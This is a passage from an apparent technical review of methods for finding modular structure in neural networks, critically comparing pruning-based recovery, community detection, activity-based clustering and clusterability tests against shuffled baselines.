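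Patil and colleagues chose their clustering method by testing combinations of settings on networks trained on the same four function graphs they used to validate the whole procedure. The score for choosing the number of groups mattered most. M and a standard alternative, the silhouette index, both gave a success rate of 0.99, while two other standard scores gave 0.49, regardless of how the distances were measured. Users with an unknown task could not run this check, and could not tell from these results whether the same settings suited their task.

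The method assumes that units working on the same sub-function feed the same later units. That assumption fails in the seven-unit network. The inputs separate correctly, because x1 and x2 lead to h1 while x3 and x4 lead to h2. But both hidden units lead only to y, so they form one group. This group merges with y, and neither pair of inputs can join it, because each pair supplies only half of the group's incoming connections. The resulting modules are {x1, x2}, {x3, x4} and {h1, h2, y}, which puts both AND gates in the same module as the OR. If each sub-function occupied several layers, the earlier units of different sub-functions would still have different destinations, and probably only the last layer of each would end up in the wrong module.

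### Grouping by the whole pattern of connections

Including incoming connections would separate the two AND gates. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) included them several years before Neural Sculpting was published. Units in the same layer aren't connected to one another, so the method finds communities in each layer by comparing the units' connections to both neighbouring layers.

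The networks used sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and were trained with an L1 penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. After training, only weights with an absolute value of at least ξ counted as connections.

The grouping comes from a statistical model in which each community c has a probability πc of containing a given unit. It also has a typical pattern of connections: τc,i is the probability that a connection into the community comes from unit i in the layer before, and τ′c,j is the probability that a connection out of it goes to unit j in the layer after. The method alternates between two calculations. For each unit k, it computes the probability of belonging to each community,

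qk,c ∝ πc × Π τc,i × Π τ′c,j,

where the products run over the units that k is connected to. It then recalculates the communities' patterns from these probabilities. Watanabe and colleagues repeated this for 200 rounds from ten random starting points, kept the best-fitting result, and assigned each unit to its most probable community.

In the seven-unit network, h1 and h2 have the same outgoing connection but no incoming connections in common. A model with two communities in that layer would fit best if it put h1 and h2 in different communities.

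The method's main test used a task made from three independent networks, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs. Watanabe and colleagues trained one larger network on the combined data, and the method divided it into three independent networks. They then made the tasks overlap by adding bundles of connections between randomly chosen parts of the three original networks. The method still divided the units almost correctly with up to seven extra bundles, but not with eight or more. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, repeated the independent case with two hidden layers and found that each community was related only to the inputs and outputs of its own network. Independent networks are an easier case than a compositional task because they never combine their results, so grouping units by their incoming connections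 gives the same groups as using their outgoing connections.

The threshold ξ affected how strongly the clarity of the communities correlated with performance. On similar three-part data, Watanabe and colleagues trained networks 300 times for each setting and tested whether those with clearer communities, as measured by a version of Q, made smaller errors on new data. With the strongest L1 penalty, the correlation between Q and error was −0.24 at ξ = 0.1, −0.43 at ξ = 0.3 and 0.04 at ξ = 0.6. With weaker penalties, it was still −0.44 or stronger at ξ = 0.6, so whether that threshold hides the relationship depends on the penalty. On real data about 1,905 Japanese municipalities, the correlation was only −0.03.

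### Grouping by activity and sensitivity

Connections are only indirect evidence of what a unit does. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped units by their behaviour on data instead. They distinguished upstream similarity (how similarly inputs affect two units) from downstream similarity (how similarly the two units affect the outputs), and measured each in two ways. Every measure in the table is an absolute value, taken after averaging over test images.

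| Measure | Direction | Similarity of units i and j |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | How far their activations hᵢ and hⱼ vary together |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | Σ (∂hᵢ/∂x)(∂hⱼ/∂x) over the inputs x |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | Σ (∂y/∂hᵢ)(∂y/∂hⱼ) over the outputs y |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the loss |

The Hessian measures whether the effect of changing one unit in a pair depends on the other. Lange and colleagues used each measure in its original form and in a normalised form, Sᵢⱼ/√(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), for a total of eight measures.

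They then searched for the grouping with the highest Q, treating similarities as if they were connections. The search also determines the number of groups, which was rarely more than six for a layer of 64 units. But using Q assumes that a model of random connections is the right baseline for judging similarity. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this model may not suit units that are similar in function rather than connected.

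The experiment used 270 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to classify handwritten digits. They were trained under 30 settings of weight penalties and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The analysis excluded 21 networks with test accuracy below 80% and included the other 249, along with 500 untrained ones.

Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, especially on the upstream measures, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, and they concluded that dropout had made the units within each group behave like near-copies. Copies are useful when dropout may remove any unit, but they have little to do with dividing a task into sub-functions, so a high Q can be a sign of redundancy. Lange and colleagues suggest that the same effect may explain why Filan and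 colleagues also found dropout networks more clusterable.

The researchers had also expected the eight measures to agree on the groups. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, and so did the downstream ones, but there was little agreement between the two families.

Upstream and downstream measures can disagree without either family being wrong. In the seven-unit network, h1 and h2 compute different sub-functions but have the same role in the final step. They respond to different inputs and have zero covariance across the sixteen possible inputs, so both upstream measures separate them. But a change in either has the same effect on y, so both downstream measures give them the highest possible normalised similarity.

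Learned sub-functions of this kind can't explain Lange and colleagues' results, however. The mismatch between upstream and downstream groups was already present in the untrained networks, and training reduced it slightly. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures also existed before training, but the agreement among the upstream measures emerged only with training. Lange and colleagues also point out that digit classification may have no meaningful modular solution.

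### Rescaling the weights

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. The network still produces the same outputs and every unit still responds to the same inputs, but the weighted graph is different.

Rescaling a hidden unit's weights can move it from one group to another. Suppose groups A and B each have internal edges with a total weight of 9, and a hidden unit h receives a connection of weight 4 from A and sends one of weight 1 to B. The n-cut is 0.09 if h joins A and 0.35 if it joins B, so h belongs in A. Dividing h's incoming weight by 4 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 4 swaps the two scores, so h then belongs in B.

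*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of Filan and colleagues' work, points out that multiplying all the weights by the same number is harmless, but rescaling units by different amounts is a problem. When Filan and colleagues train networks to have a low n-cut, training could lower the score just by rescaling units. To prevent this, they rescale every hidden unit after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias have a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of √2. They don't describe doing this for their other measurements.

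Fixing the scale makes the graph well defined, but the scale is still a convention. If h has no bias, setting its incoming weight to √2 makes its outgoing weight about 2.8, which puts it in B, while setting the outgoing weight to √2 would put it in A. An L2 penalty on the weights makes the choice less arbitrary, because the rescaling of a unit that minimizes the penalty gives its incoming and outgoing weights equal norms. In this example, however, both weights would then be 2, and h would fit equally well in either group.

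The other methods differ in how much rescaling affects them. Watanabe and colleagues' sigmoid units can't be rescaled in this way, but applying their threshold to a ReLU network would give results that depended on the scale. Rescaling changes Lange and colleagues' unnormalised measures but not their normalised ones, where the factors cancel. Neural Sculpting's grouping depends only on which connections exist, so rescaling a finished sparse network can't change its modules. But the edge pruning that produces this network removes the smallest weights first, so rescaling a unit before pruning can change which connections survive and how the units are grouped.

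## Recovering a structure that is already known

An obvious way to test a method for finding the parts of a task is to try it on a task whose parts are known. Patil and colleagues constructed function graphs, trained networks on their truth tables, pruned the networks, and compared the resulting modules with the original graphs. The training data contained every row of each truth table, with a little random noise added, so the experiments don't test whether the method works when a network has seen only part of a function.

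The first experiments used four graphs. One had input-separable sub-functions, one had a reused sub-function, and one had sub-functions with both properties. In the fourth, every node was strongly connected to every other, so the right answer was presumably a single module. Each graph had 36 trials, covering every combination of three widths, three depths (one to three hidden layers) and four random seeds. A trial succeeded if the method found a module corresponding to an input-separable or reused sub-function.

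In slides presenting the work, Patil and colleagues report 35 successes out of 36 for the graph with a reused sub-function and 36 out of 36 for each of the other graphs. The perfect score on the strongly connected graph is useful because only that graph tests for false alarms. A method that split every network into modules would have failed on it.

These scores are less impressive than they look because the same four graphs were used to tune the clustering and choose the learning rate and batch size. The 143 successes in 144 trials also match the 0.99 success rate reported for the chosen clustering settings, so the tuning and validation may even have used the same networks. The scores show that the method can work on small tasks after tuning, but the later experiments, which use other tasks, better show how well it works in general.

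The definition of success also seems to depend on the network's depth. The graph with the reused sub-function has four levels, counting inputs and outputs, while a network with one hidden layer has only three. Patil and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer yield a single module, because the graph collapses into a dense one at that depth. But 12 of the 36 trials used one hidden layer and 35 trials counted as successes, so at least 11 of those 12 must have succeeded, apparently by finding the collapsed graph.

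The success criterion also concerns wiring alone and does not include a check of what the units compute.

### Reuse, overlap and depth

The method recovered input-separable sub-functions much more reliably than a reused sub-function. In the tuning experiments, it found the input-separable sub-functions with all four seeds at every learning rate and batch size that let the dense networks learn the task. In networks with two or three hidden layers, its success rate for the reused sub-function was between 0 and 0.5 at learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01, and between 0.5 and 1 at rates of 0.05 and 0.1.

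The difference probably arises because the truth table determines which inputs an output depends on, but does not require a network to compute an intermediate result once and share it. If y1 does not depend on x3, a network can lose every path between them and still give the right answers, so a procedure that keeps removing connections will tend to remove those paths. Sharing only lets the network be smaller, so pruning has to get close to the smallest network that gives the right answers before it finds sharing.

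This would also explain why recovery improved with reuse. Patil and colleagues varied how many outputs, from one to eight, used each of the two gates in the narrow middle of the graph. The success rate tended to rise with the number of outputs. They suggest that learning the two gates may not be efficient when few outputs need them.

Counting connections makes the suggestion more precise. Suppose that three units in the first hidden layer feed two gates in the second, and that r outputs copy each gate. This structure needs 6 connections into the gates and 2r out of them. Alternatively, the second layer could pass the three values on unchanged, and each output could combine them directly, which needs 3 connections into the second layer and 6r out of it. With r = 1, the intended structure needs 8 connections and the alternative needs 9. With r = 8, they need 22 and 51. A search for the sparsest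 network therefore favors the intended structure by only one connection when each gate is used once, but by 29 when each is used eight times.

In one experiment, two sub-functions each read four inputs, and the number they shared ranged from none to all four. Patil and colleagues checked whether the method separated the shared inputs from the others, whether it found the two output sub-functions, and whether every hidden unit belonged to one of the two output modules. Success rates fell as the overlap increased and when fewer outputs used each sub-function. With three shared inputs, the early hidden layers tended to merge, but deeper networks still separated the output sub-functions accurately.

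The failures more likely come from pruned networks whose hidden units serve both sub-functions, as expected from unit pruning's bias towards shared units, than from the clustering step. If a pruned network kept the two sub-functions in separate hidden units, a shared input would feed into both sets of units and every other input into only one. Assuming the two sets are the same size, the clustering score M would be lowest for the three intended groups of inputs, whether the sub-functions shared one, two or three inputs.

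Depth matters because two steps cannot share a layer if one needs the other's result. Networks with fewer than three hidden layers therefore merged the later steps of the task whose graph has five levels. Even when the researchers compared each network with the graph appropriate to its depth, they recovered the exact structure more often when more outputs used the output sub-functions.

Extra depth seems to do less harm, since a unit can pass a value to the next layer. The graph with input-separable sub-functions fits in a network with one hidden layer, but the method also succeeded in every trial with two or three. Someone studying an unknown task could therefore start with a deep network, or keep adding layers until the modules stop changing.

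### Handwritten digits

In the simpler of the two digit tasks, the network classified two handwritten digits at once. It received both images together and had twenty outputs, ten for each digit. Patil and colleagues again ran 36 trials, this time with two to four hidden layers of 392, 784 or 1,568 units. They obtained two completely separate modules in 31 trials according to the paper's main text, but 33 according to its appendix.

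Either figure is a good result for networks of this size, but the structure is an easy one to recover. Each label depends on only one image, and the data included equally many examples of each pair of digits. One image therefore carried no information about the other's label, and the network never had to combine its two classifications.

The harder task did require combining the two digits. Each digit was between 0 and 7, so it could be written as three bits, and the network had to compute three Boolean functions of the resulting six bits. The intended structure therefore recognised each digit separately and then used the results in three output sub-functions. The slides show networks with two to five hidden layers.

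The method usually found the three output modules. It found separate modules for the two images only in the deeper networks. In shallower networks, the early layers formed a single module. The middle layers rarely separated at any depth, and one or two of them usually formed a module of their own. Patil and colleagues suggest that these units may be learning representations needed to recognise the digits, and that even their deepest networks may have been too shallow to capture the underlying function.

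Another possible explanation is that the clustering rule looks only at where a unit's connections lead. Suppose some middle units compute the bits of the left digit and others compute those of the right digit. If the output functions combine bits from both digits, the connections of both sets of units can lead to the same places, and the rule will then group the units together even though the network computes the two digits separately. The same weakness put both AND gates in one group in the seven-unit example.

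It is also possible that the network never computes the bits. It is trained only to get the three final answers right, not to identify either digit, and it might reach those answers through features of the images that don't correspond to particular bits. Or it might keep the information about the two digits separate, but not in separate units. Saha and colleagues found such separation in vision models as well as in their recurrent networks.

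Checking which middle units receive paths from both images would help to distinguish these explanations. A unit that receives paths from only one image can't be mixing the digits, whatever group the clustering puts it in. If most middle units receive paths from both, the merging is not just a result of how the rule groups units.

The digit tasks used different thresholds from the Boolean tasks. The threshold for merging groups across layers was 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the method applied the separability test whenever the lowest value of M was above −0.3 instead of −0.2. Patil and colleagues do not explain how they set either threshold. Less tidy networks may well need looser thresholds, but a user with a new dataset would not know which values to choose, and the published success rates do not show how much the choice matters.

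### When several graphs fit the same function

On the five-level task, unsuccessful trials often recovered graphs that were valid for the function but less economical. On a related task, a common alternative had only two extra connections. These trials counted as failures to recover the overall structure, but they could still count as successes for an individual sub-function if the method found a matching module.

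In such a trial, pruning has failed to find the most economical network, but the diagram may still describe the pruned network accurately. The success rate therefore combines how often pruning finds the most economical network with how often the modules correctly describe the network it finds. A user would want to know these rates separately, and the second could be considerably higher than the combined rate.

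Some tasks have several equally small solutions. When Patil and colleagues changed the five-level task so that each output sub-function was used only once, several graphs with the same number of levels had equally many nodes and connections. Two networks with three hidden layers recovered different graphs of the same function, as did two networks with four. Neither the truth table nor a preference for fewer connections gives a reason to choose one graph over another, so calling one of them *the* structure of the task would be arbitrary.

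Even the same wiring can support different algorithms. Take exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1. A network with two hidden units can compute it in at least three ways:

- (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x2 AND NOT x1)
- (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2)
- ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

In each case, both inputs feed both hidden units, and both hidden units feed the output, but the intermediate values differ. In the ReLU version, one hidden unit counts how many inputs are on, so it can take the value 2, which no gate in a function graph can produce. Checking only which connections exist cannot distinguish these algorithms, but recording the hidden units' values on all four input rows would.

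A function graph may also be too narrow to describe what a network can do. When the two sub-functions in the overlap experiment shared all their inputs, Patil and colleagues could not interpret some networks' structures using any valid function graph. Those networks might have used arithmetic that AND, OR and pass-through gates cannot express, or the method might have grouped their units badly.

Redundancy in the data also creates ambiguity. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) trained networks on data from random logic circuits and compared the learned weights with the circuits. Sometimes two nodes in a circuit copied the same earlier node, so their values always agreed. A later unit could produce the same output by taking input from either copy with weight w, or from both with weights pw and (1 − p)w, so the learned weights could differ from the original circuit's. Pruning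 might leave a single connection, but which copy survived would be a matter of chance.

One network may even provide two decompositions of the same function. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same pair of inputs. They added a penalty that favours small or zero weights, but did not divide the hidden layers between the tasks. To find the part responsible for each function, they set each weight to zero in turn, measured the effect on that function's output, and kept the most influential weights in each layer. The resulting subnetworks preserved much of the accuracy on their own functions and did worse on the others. The results were similar when a and b were images of handwritten digits.

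The separation was clearest near the outputs, as in the harder digit task of Neural Sculpting. Shi and colleagues scored how concentrated each weight's importance was on one function. By the end of training, the median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.88 with a fairly strong penalty and 0.28 with none, while the first layer remained comparatively unspecialised.

They then connected the extracted parts along different pathways and rebuilt the composite function a(a + b) without retraining. Since a(a + b) = a² + ab, the parts could add first and then multiply, or multiply first and then add. But the original network had also learned a(a + b) directly, as one of its five tasks, and rebuilding the function from its parts doesn't show that the network used either route for that task.

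When a task's structure is unknown, agreement between networks would be more informative than any one diagram. An analyst could train several networks from different random starting points, prune them all, and compare the smallest results. If equally small networks had different modules, that would show that the task did not determine the structure. If they all had the same modules, that would be good evidence about how small networks can do the task, though the original dense networks might still have worked differently.

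### Later work

This kind of repetition takes a lot of compute with the published procedure. For one Boolean graph, trying all 70 combinations of pruning steps in each of 36 trials requires up to 2,520 pruning runs, each with many rounds of retraining. In their slides, Patil and colleagues listed making the method more efficient and applying it to larger models and datasets as future work.

They do not seem to have published either extension. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning papers, lists two later papers by Patil, both from 2025, and neither appears to develop the recovery method. No one seems to have published an independent replication of the results.

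The more closely related of the two papers, *How Can Knowledge of a Task’s Modular Structure Improve Generalization* (Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis, 2025), starts with a task's known structure instead of trying to recover it. It gave networks different amounts of information about that structure and measured how well they learned. The networks ranged from ordinary dense ones to hierarchical ones that reused modules. Reusing modules significantly improved both learning efficiency and performance on new data, and was particularly helpful when training data was scarce. Recovering a task's structure could therefore have practical value, but these experiments supplied the structure by hand, so they don't show whether modules found by pruning would bring the same benefits.

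Other researchers have recovered known Boolean structure without the pruning step. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) trained networks on randomly chosen formulas that combine inputs in pairs, then tried to work out the pairs from the first layer's weights. The method matches each input with the other input whose weights to the hidden units have the most similar pattern of sizes. This makes sense if a hidden unit that helps to compute x1 AND x2 has large weights from both. The test covered a range of network and training-set sizes, with ten random formulas for each combination. When a network was trained on enough examples to make few errors on new ones, the method recovered the pairs almost perfectly.

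This result qualifies the case for pruning. Patil and colleagues found that path strengths in their deeper dense networks did not reveal the sub-functions, but a different measure of dense weights can reveal some kinds of structure, as it did here. It had a large advantage, however, because the formula was assumed to be made of pairs, and the only task was to find which inputs belonged together. Neural Sculpting must also find the number, sizes and order of the sub-functions.

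## Comparing clusters with chance

When a task's structure is unknown, there is no function graph to check the groups against, but an analyst can still test whether the network divides more cleanly than it would by chance. A clustering algorithm always returns groups, and because it searches for the best division, its result can reflect random unevenness in the weights. A low n-cut, meaning that little edge weight crosses between groups, should therefore be compared with a baseline.

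### Choosing a baseline

Filan and colleagues first compared trained networks with untrained ones. If the edges were unrelated to a division into 12 groups of equal volume, 11/12 of the edge weight would cross group boundaries and the n-cut would be 11. Untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so the algorithm found slightly better groups even in random weights. Networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, averaged 8.880 after pruning.

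Much of this drop occurs because pruning leaves relatively few connections, of unequal strength, which makes a network easier to divide however those connections are arranged. To account for this, Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with 50 shuffled copies, which keep each layer's sparsity and distribution of weights but not the arrangement of its connections. The copies of the pruned MNIST networks averaged 9.183. Sparsity and unequal weights therefore explain about four-fifths of the drop from roughly 10.3 to 8.880, and only the remaining 0.3 depends on which units the connections join.

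A full shuffle also changes which connections exist. Filan and colleagues therefore made other copies that kept the pruned connections at zero and rearranged only the surviving weights. If a trained network is also more clusterable than these copies, its clusters depend on where the strong weights are, not just on which connections pruning removed. All the example networks they plotted were more clusterable than expected from these copies. The copies were more clusterable than full shuffles, which suggests that pruning tends to remove connections between groups.

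*Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan, Hod and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the same work that used 4 groups and 320 shuffles, reports more mixed results for individual networks. Ten of the pruned networks were trained without dropout to classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. All ten beat every full shuffle. None beat every shuffled copy that kept the same connections pruned, but each scored better than the average of those copies. On MNIST without dropout, seven of ten networks beat all such copies, but in nine of the ten, the surviving connections were on average less clusterable than randomly placed ones.

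The pattern was clearer with dropout. The MNIST networks averaged 1.84, copies with the same connections 1.90, and fully shuffled copies 2.04, so the choice of connections accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. The test may still be weaker than it looks, because the p-values in these tables rise in steps of about 0.031, as they would if the 320 copies were really 32 distinct copies counted ten times each.

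None of these baselines isolates the effect of some units having more connections than others. A full shuffle evens out such differences, while keeping every surviving connection in place also keeps any clusters those connections form. A better control would change which units are connected while keeping each unit's number of connections. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), for example, artificial networks wired like a biological brain seemed to have an advantage over randomly wired ones, but the advantage disappeared when the random networks preserved each unit's number of connections.

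*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a study of the wiring of a fly larva's brain, uses the same kind of control. If rewired copies with the same numbers and strengths of connections reproduce a property, those statistics are enough to explain it. If they don't, the property depends on the exact wiring. A stricter version also fixes the number of connections between each pair of 18 cell classes.

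Filan and colleagues did not include this kind of control, so part of the difference they found could arise because some neurons have more connections than others. For example, the corners of MNIST images are nearly always blank, so pruning may remove most of the corner pixels' connections, while a shuffle gives them as many as any other pixel.

### How large the differences are

With 50 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02. A network gets this value whenever its n-cut is lower than every shuffled copy's, however small the gap, so the size of the difference is more informative. The table covers pruned networks divided into 12 groups. It gives the average n-cut over five networks of each kind and, in brackets, the approximate share of edge weight that crosses group boundaries (the n-cut divided by 12). VGG is a larger convolutional network, trained here on CIFAR-10,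 a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Pruned network | Trained | Shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 8.880 (74%) | 9.183 (77%) | 5 of 5 |
| The same with dropout | 8.350 (70%) | 9.247 (77%) | 5 of 5 |
| The same with an L2 penalty | 8.335 (69%) | 8.599 (72%) | 3 of 5 |
| The same with an L1 penalty | 10.063 (84%) | 2.72 (23%) | 0 of 5 |
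| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.462 (87%) | 10.034 (84%) | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.133 (68%) | 3.603 (30%) | 0 of 5 |
| VGG with dropout, CIFAR-10 | 6.341 (53%) | 7.977 (66%) | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected MNIST networks were reliably but only slightly more clusterable than their copies. About 74% of their edge weight crossed group boundaries, compared with 77% in the copies. Before pruning, the difference was about one percentage point. Even after pruning, most of a typical group's connection strength leads out of it, so the groups are hardly separate modules.

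Dropout widened the gap to more than seven points. Lange and colleagues suggest that this is because dropout makes units near-copies of one another. If so, some of the strongest results in the table reflect redundancy rather than a division into sub-functions.

Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs. Each beat at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, but a difference of many standard deviations could still be tiny. ResNet-50 scored 4.125 and its copies averaged 4.185, a difference of half a percentage point in the share of edge weight that crossed boundaries. This was about 60 standard deviations because the copies varied so little. The difference for ResNet-18 was ten times as large (7.90 against 8.51) but only about two standard deviations, because its copies varied more.

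Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six networks, at 2.906, but its shuffled copies scored almost as low, at 2.938. Filan and colleagues think its low score probably comes from its modular architecture. Shuffling weights within layers leaves that architecture intact, which would explain the copies' low scores. By this comparison, learning accounts for little of the clustering.

The results for the small convolutional networks count against the idea that using fewer connections generally produces modules. Before pruning, the networks trained on MNIST with an L2 penalty were far more clusterable than their copies, scoring 8.050 against 10.252 (lower is more clusterable). After pruning, they were less clusterable than their copies, scoring 10.754 against 9.764. Pruning therefore turned an advantage of 18 percentage points into a disadvantage of 8.

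The results with an L1 penalty are stranger, mostly because only 23% of the edge weight in the shuffled copies crossed group boundaries, even though their wiring was random. This is probably because an L1 penalty leaves a few strong weights among many weak ones. When the weights are shuffled, many of the strong ones join two units that have no other strong connection, and each such pair is almost an isolated group. In a trained network, a unit with a strong incoming connection usually needs a strong outgoing one to affect the answer, so the strong connections form longer chains that are harder to cut. If this is right, the copies are clusterable for reasons unrelated to useful modules, and a trained network can score worse than chance without being badly organised.

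Trained networks had a smaller advantage over their shuffled copies when there were very few groups. For pruned MNIST networks without dropout, the advantage was one percentage point with 4 groups. With 2 groups, the trained networks did slightly worse than their copies (0.333 against 0.330).

### Learning random labels

Training might make networks more clusterable simply by updating their weights many times, or only if the updates improve their answers. To find out which, Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on images of random pixels, each with a random label from 0 to 9.

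The first set had 60,000 images, too many for the networks to memorise in the usual 20 epochs of training and 20 of pruning, so their accuracy stayed at chance. Before pruning, they averaged 10.289, which is within the range for untrained networks. After pruning, they averaged 9.336 and their shuffled copies 9.326, and none of the ten beat all of its copies. Neither dropout nor training for 1,000 epochs made a difference. In the 2020 version, 4 of 20 networks given the longer training beat all of their shuffled copies when divided into 4 groups, which the researchers called somewhat ambiguous.

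They then made memorisation possible by training on only 3,000 images, always in the same order, for 100 epochs before pruning and 100 during it. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels. These networks averaged 8.746 after pruning, compared with 9.154 for their copies, and all ten scored lower than every copy. With dropout, only some networks memorised the labels, and six of ten scored lower than every copy.

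The extra epochs don't explain the difference. Counting repeats, the memorising networks trained on 600,000 images, while the networks that learned nothing in the first experiment trained on 2.4 million. Blank corners can't explain it either, since the random images had none.

Random labels are not built from simpler functions that a network could compute and combine. Yet the networks that memorised them had an advantage of 3.4 percentage points over their copies, compared with 2.5 for the networks that learned to read digits. The clustering score therefore tracks learning, including memorisation, so a good score alone is not evidence of a compositional algorithm. The memorising networks may still have been organised internally, for instance with different groups of units recognising different images, but that would divide the examples among the units without breaking the task into steps.

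### Clusters planted before training

Filan and colleagues also found that they could create clusters without reference to the task. Before training, they randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and those between units with the same tag by 4.6, which kept the average size of the weights the same. They then trained and pruned the networks as usual.

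On MNIST, these networks had an average n-cut of 5.750, compared with 9.200 for their shuffled copies, so 48% of the edge weight crossed group boundaries, compared with 77% in the copies. This was the largest gap in the study, and the networks classified new digits about as well as ordinary ones. Presumably the clusters largely followed the tags, which had nothing to do with digits. Training could have given the tagged groups different functions, but the n-cut would not show this. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks. Small ones were more clusterable than their shuffled copies before pruning but less so afterwards.

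Another method penalised networks during training for being hard to divide, as measured by the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. In small networks trained on shrunken MNIST images, the penalty lowered the n-cut after pruning from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Seven of ten penalised networks were more clusterable than all of their copies, compared with four of ten without the penalty. Before pruning, however, the penalised networks were less clusterable than their copies, with an n-cut of 8.93 against 8.14.

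### Tasks designed to divide

If clusters reflect separate computations, networks should be more clusterable when trained on tasks that favor separate computations. Filan and colleagues tested this by squeezing two images side by side into one. In the "same" version, both images belonged to one class, and the network had to name it. In the "different" version, the network had to add the two class numbers and give the last digit of the sum. The "different" task should encourage a network to process each half separately before combining the results, whereas the "same" task can be solved from either half alone.

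The prediction held for MNIST digits. Pruned networks on the "different" task had an n-cut of 8.460, against 9.181 for their copies, an advantage of 6 percentage points. On the "same" task, the advantage was just under 1 point (8.923 against 9.036). With clothes, the advantages on the two tasks were nearly equal, at 3.4 and 2.9 points, and the networks on the "different" task had the higher raw n-cut.

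The MNIST result is the study's best evidence that a task's structure affects clustering, but the tasks differ in difficulty as well. Pruned networks got 99.5% of new examples right on the "same" task and 94% on the "different" one, and a harder task may change the weights in other ways. Filan and colleagues also report only the n-cut scores, which don't show whether the groups separated the left image from the right. Clune and colleagues did check for a left–right split in their evolved networks.

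Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image, so the researchers put the two images in separate input channels instead. Networks trained on the "different" task were again somewhat more clusterable than those trained on the "same" task, but after pruning, no network on either task was more clusterable than all of its copies. The graph may miss some of the structure because it omits the input layer and so doesn't show which image each channel takes its input from.

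A polynomial task produced a larger effect. The network received two numbers, x and y, and had 512 outputs. Each output was a different sum of terms chosen from the nine products of 1, x or x² with 1, y or y². Each term other than the constant appears in 256 of the sums, so a network could avoid repeated computation by calculating the terms once and combining them at the end. Pruned networks scored 8.009 and their copies 9.301, an advantage of 11 percentage points, and all five networks were more clusterable than every copy. With an L1 penalty, the networks scored 6.665 and their copies 8.468, even though the same penalty had made the digit networks far less clusterable than their copies.

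This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that the groups computed separate terms. A network that followed the intended algorithm would also have many connections between groups, because an average output needs four of the eight non-constant terms. If each term had its own group, an output could share a group with only one of them. The n-cut is low when groups have relatively few connections between them, but a compositional algorithm needs those connections to combine the groups' results.

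The researchers originally hypothesized that different regions of a network process different types of input. They tested this by mixing MNIST with LINES, a set of artificial images in which the task is to count vertical white lines. If the hypothesis were right, networks trained on the mixture should have had lower n-cuts than networks trained on either set alone. Instead, their scores fell in between. Pruned networks without dropout averaged 8.880 on MNIST, 7.361 on LINES and 7.955 on a mixture in which both sets supplied all ten classes. When LINES supplied classes 0 to 4 and MNIST supplied 5 to 9, the score was 8.26, even though this version should have been easier to divide. With dropout, the scores for the mixtures again fell between those for MNIST and LINES.

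The 2020 version also tested mixtures of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and some of those results did support the hypothesis. With 4 groups and no dropout, the average n-cut was 2.00 for networks trained on MNIST and 2.06 for those trained on CIFAR-10. It was 1.82 when every class contained images from both datasets, and 1.59 when each dataset supplied half the classes. Filan and colleagues drew no conclusion from the mixed results, though they suggested that two natural datasets might be more representative than a mixture with LINES. These comparisons used raw n-cuts rather than differences from shuffled copies, so the n-cuts could have fallen because the weights became more uneven.

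The 2021 version left out the CIFAR-10 mixtures, along with a result that had counted against the main finding. In 2020, five of ten pruned, fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout were less clusterable than all of their shuffles, and only one was more clusterable than all of them. With 2 groups instead of 4, nine of ten were more clusterable than all of their shuffles, the reverse of the pattern on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. These networks classified only about 42% of new images correctly, which was a good reason to replace them. The pruned VGG networks used instead classified 88–91% correctly. The later version also added the ImageNet networks, the paired images and the polynomial task, and increased the number of groups from 4 to 12. Its wording is more cautious, too. The 2020 version used "modular" and "clusterable" more or less interchangeably, while the 2021 version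 claims only clusterability and says that this gives hope that networks are "also in some sense modular".

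## Whether the clusters do different jobs

A low n-cut shows that a group of units is only weakly connected to the rest of the network, but the group may still do nothing that the others don't. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters do different jobs in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (earlier titled *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*). The team and clustering method were much the same as in the clusterability study. The networks were dense, so the results concern clustering without pruning.

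Hod and colleagues started from an ideal case in which the overall task requires every sub-task, each group of units performs exactly one, and no two groups perform the same one. Removing a group from such a network would hurt performance, since no other part could do its work, and the units within a group would respond to related features of the input. The researchers call the first property importance and the second coherence. They offer these properties as a way to find groups that deserve closer study, though neither proves that a group computes a sub-function.

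### Importance and coherence

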